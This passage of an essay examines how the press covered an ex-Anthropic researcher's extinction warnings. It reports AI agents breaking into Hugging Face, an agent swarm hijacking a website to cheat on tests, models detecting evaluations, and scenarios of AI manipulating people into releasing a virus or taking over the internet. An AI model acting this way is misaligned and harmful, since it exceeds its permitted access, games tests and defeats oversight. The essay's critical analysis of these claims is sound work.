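An insider can also report events that the company hasn't published, but Coxon reported few. According to Mint's summary of his Axios interview, he said that models which recognise when someone is testing them had become a routine part of the work. The International AI Safety Report had already described that behaviour in February.

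When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July. He had worked at OpenAI but had moved to Anthropic about two months before the break-in. Since he apparently wasn't there when it happened, he had no obvious advantage on this subject over an attentive reader of the published reports.

He said the agents had acted "entirely of their own accord". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, stressed that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Both descriptions can be true, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, even though the engineers had left that route open. Deciding which description better summarizes the incident requires logs and test settings rather than a witness's impression.

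Outsiders supplied some of the most specific new information about misbehaving AI systems. LBC notes that just before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a publicly editable German site and used it to help cheat in tests.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His complaint was about what the pressure to win would lead to. Few headlines mentioned this admission, but it may be his most valuable statement about conduct inside the companies. Because it weakens his case, readers have more reason to believe it than his charge that neither company was acting responsibly.

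### What will happen to humanity

Coxon's job gave him some knowledge of how fast models were improving, which helps in guessing when a superintelligence might arrive. Whether such a machine could kill everyone also depends on laboratories, weapons, supply chains and governments. Marcus thought that question was outside the expertise of people like Coxon, who in his view know nothing about how wars work. He also said Coxon hadn't made his argument explicit.

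Coxon partly conceded this. He wrote on X that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, who called the scenarios "sci-fi" and thought they helped the companies recruit. His council role brings him closer to OpenAI than most critics, but it doesn't make him an expert on pandemics either.

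Specialists in the relevant fields were more informative. Eric Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor who doubted that an AI could easily make a lethal virus, told CNN in a report on Scripps News that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but that laws and controls on supplies keep people from building such weapons. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, said that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied to the general objection by saying that a clever enough AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, since researchers already ask chatbots which experiments to run. His scenario explains how an AI could act without hands, but the plan would still have to get past the controls that Xing describes.

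The probabilities have the weakest support. Talking Points Memo mocked insiders who describe themselves as "under 10%" or "50+" people, and asked where the figures came from. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, cited two earlier forecasts to The Irish Times. In one, nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. In the other, 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The events and periods differ, but Véliz thinks the gap shows that people are "clueless". She trusts the lower figure more, though that also requires a judgement about which forecasters to believe.

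Ball wrote that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air", which is "not how probabilities work". But a personal estimate is a legitimate use of probability, and people who bet on elections make one whenever they accept odds. Listeners still need to know what an estimate depends on, so an interviewer could have asked Hubinger what result in the next year would move him to 1% or to 50%. He has a better view of alignment research than almost anyone because of his position, and his statement that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve the problem is more informative than his percentage.

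Readers will soon be able to check some of Coxon's claims. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told the BBC that AI agents might realistically take over the internet within six months to a year. If neither happens, that will count against his judgement, but only slightly, because he said only that they could happen.

### Did anyone ask where the claims came from?

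Ball mainly complained that journalists had done remarkably little to examine where the claims came from, and had assumed that people who make a technology know best. He thought CNN's interviewer should have answered Coxon's reference to the Hugging Face attack by asking whether that was all he had. Ball accepted, however, that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere.

The Newsnight exchange supports his complaint. But in the week it appeared, CNN ran the report in which Xing and Lin spoke, which opened with the question of how software would kill 8.3 billion people. The BBC broadcast "Wow" and later tracked down the people who were laughing. So both broadcasters first gave an insider air time and then tested what insiders had said, though some viewers will have seen only the interview. A live interviewer with a few seconds to think of the next question can't telephone a microbiologist, as a reporter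 with a few days can.

Emily Bender criticized how the press constructed expertise in this same news cycle. She wanted many kinds of expertise, and the coverage did include a philosopher, a nuclear security specialist and a biologist. But they mostly commented on a claim that someone from the industry had already framed, which is close to what she described.

The news site Zeteo made the two-sided format explicit by publishing an essay by Nate Soares saying the threat was real. It followed this with *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, a sceptical essay by the technology critic and podcast host Paris Marx. Publishing two opposing essays isn't false balance on a question that divides researchers, but neither essay represented the view of the typical respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey, who put the risk at about 10%.

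Some criticism of Coxon was careless. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon failed to say what people were supposed to do. He had suggested co-operation between companies and a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though ordinary readers can't carry out either. Townhall described AI as a complex series of "if, then" trees, which is wrong about systems that learn from data. Marcus claimed that investors put in billions more every time someone predicts extinction, but offered no figures to show that the warnings cause the investment.

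### Corrections, polls and comparisons

Few outlets seem to have revisited their coverage. Linehan's (2026) media column in The Irish Times on 22 September, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, argued that reporting on the debate "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". A day earlier, the same newspaper had misreported Hubinger's deadline, moving it forward by six years. Talking Points Memo corrected its post on the affair, but the correction concerned a mathematician's name in a different story.

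Polls that asked the public the same question just before and just after 8 September are hard to find. Even a clear jump would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because Amodei called for a slowdown four days later. Axios also pointed out that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. The 125 million views measure how often Coxon's post appeared on a screen, and some of the people who viewed it did so to mock it.

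The case shows how a number can lose its deadline as people repeat it, and how reports in the same week can describe one man as both a top researcher and an entry-level employee, but it can't establish how often journalists make such mistakes. The most credulous and most scornful articles tend to attract attention afterwards, and a sober report that gave Coxon's job, his length of service and the limits of his knowledge is easy to overlook. To measure how common the mistakes were, a researcher would need to take a random sample of stories from that fortnight and count how many gave the basis for the 10% figure or quoted a specialist from outside the industry.

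Other resignations would help too, and there may be more. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin urges staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public, because companies fear losing the people they need. Robinson's departure is already a useful comparison. He had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, so he knew more than Coxon about how the company handles risk, and he wrote mainly about its culture. If he received far less coverage, that would suggest reporters were responding more to the prospect of extinction than to what the person resigning was in a position to know.
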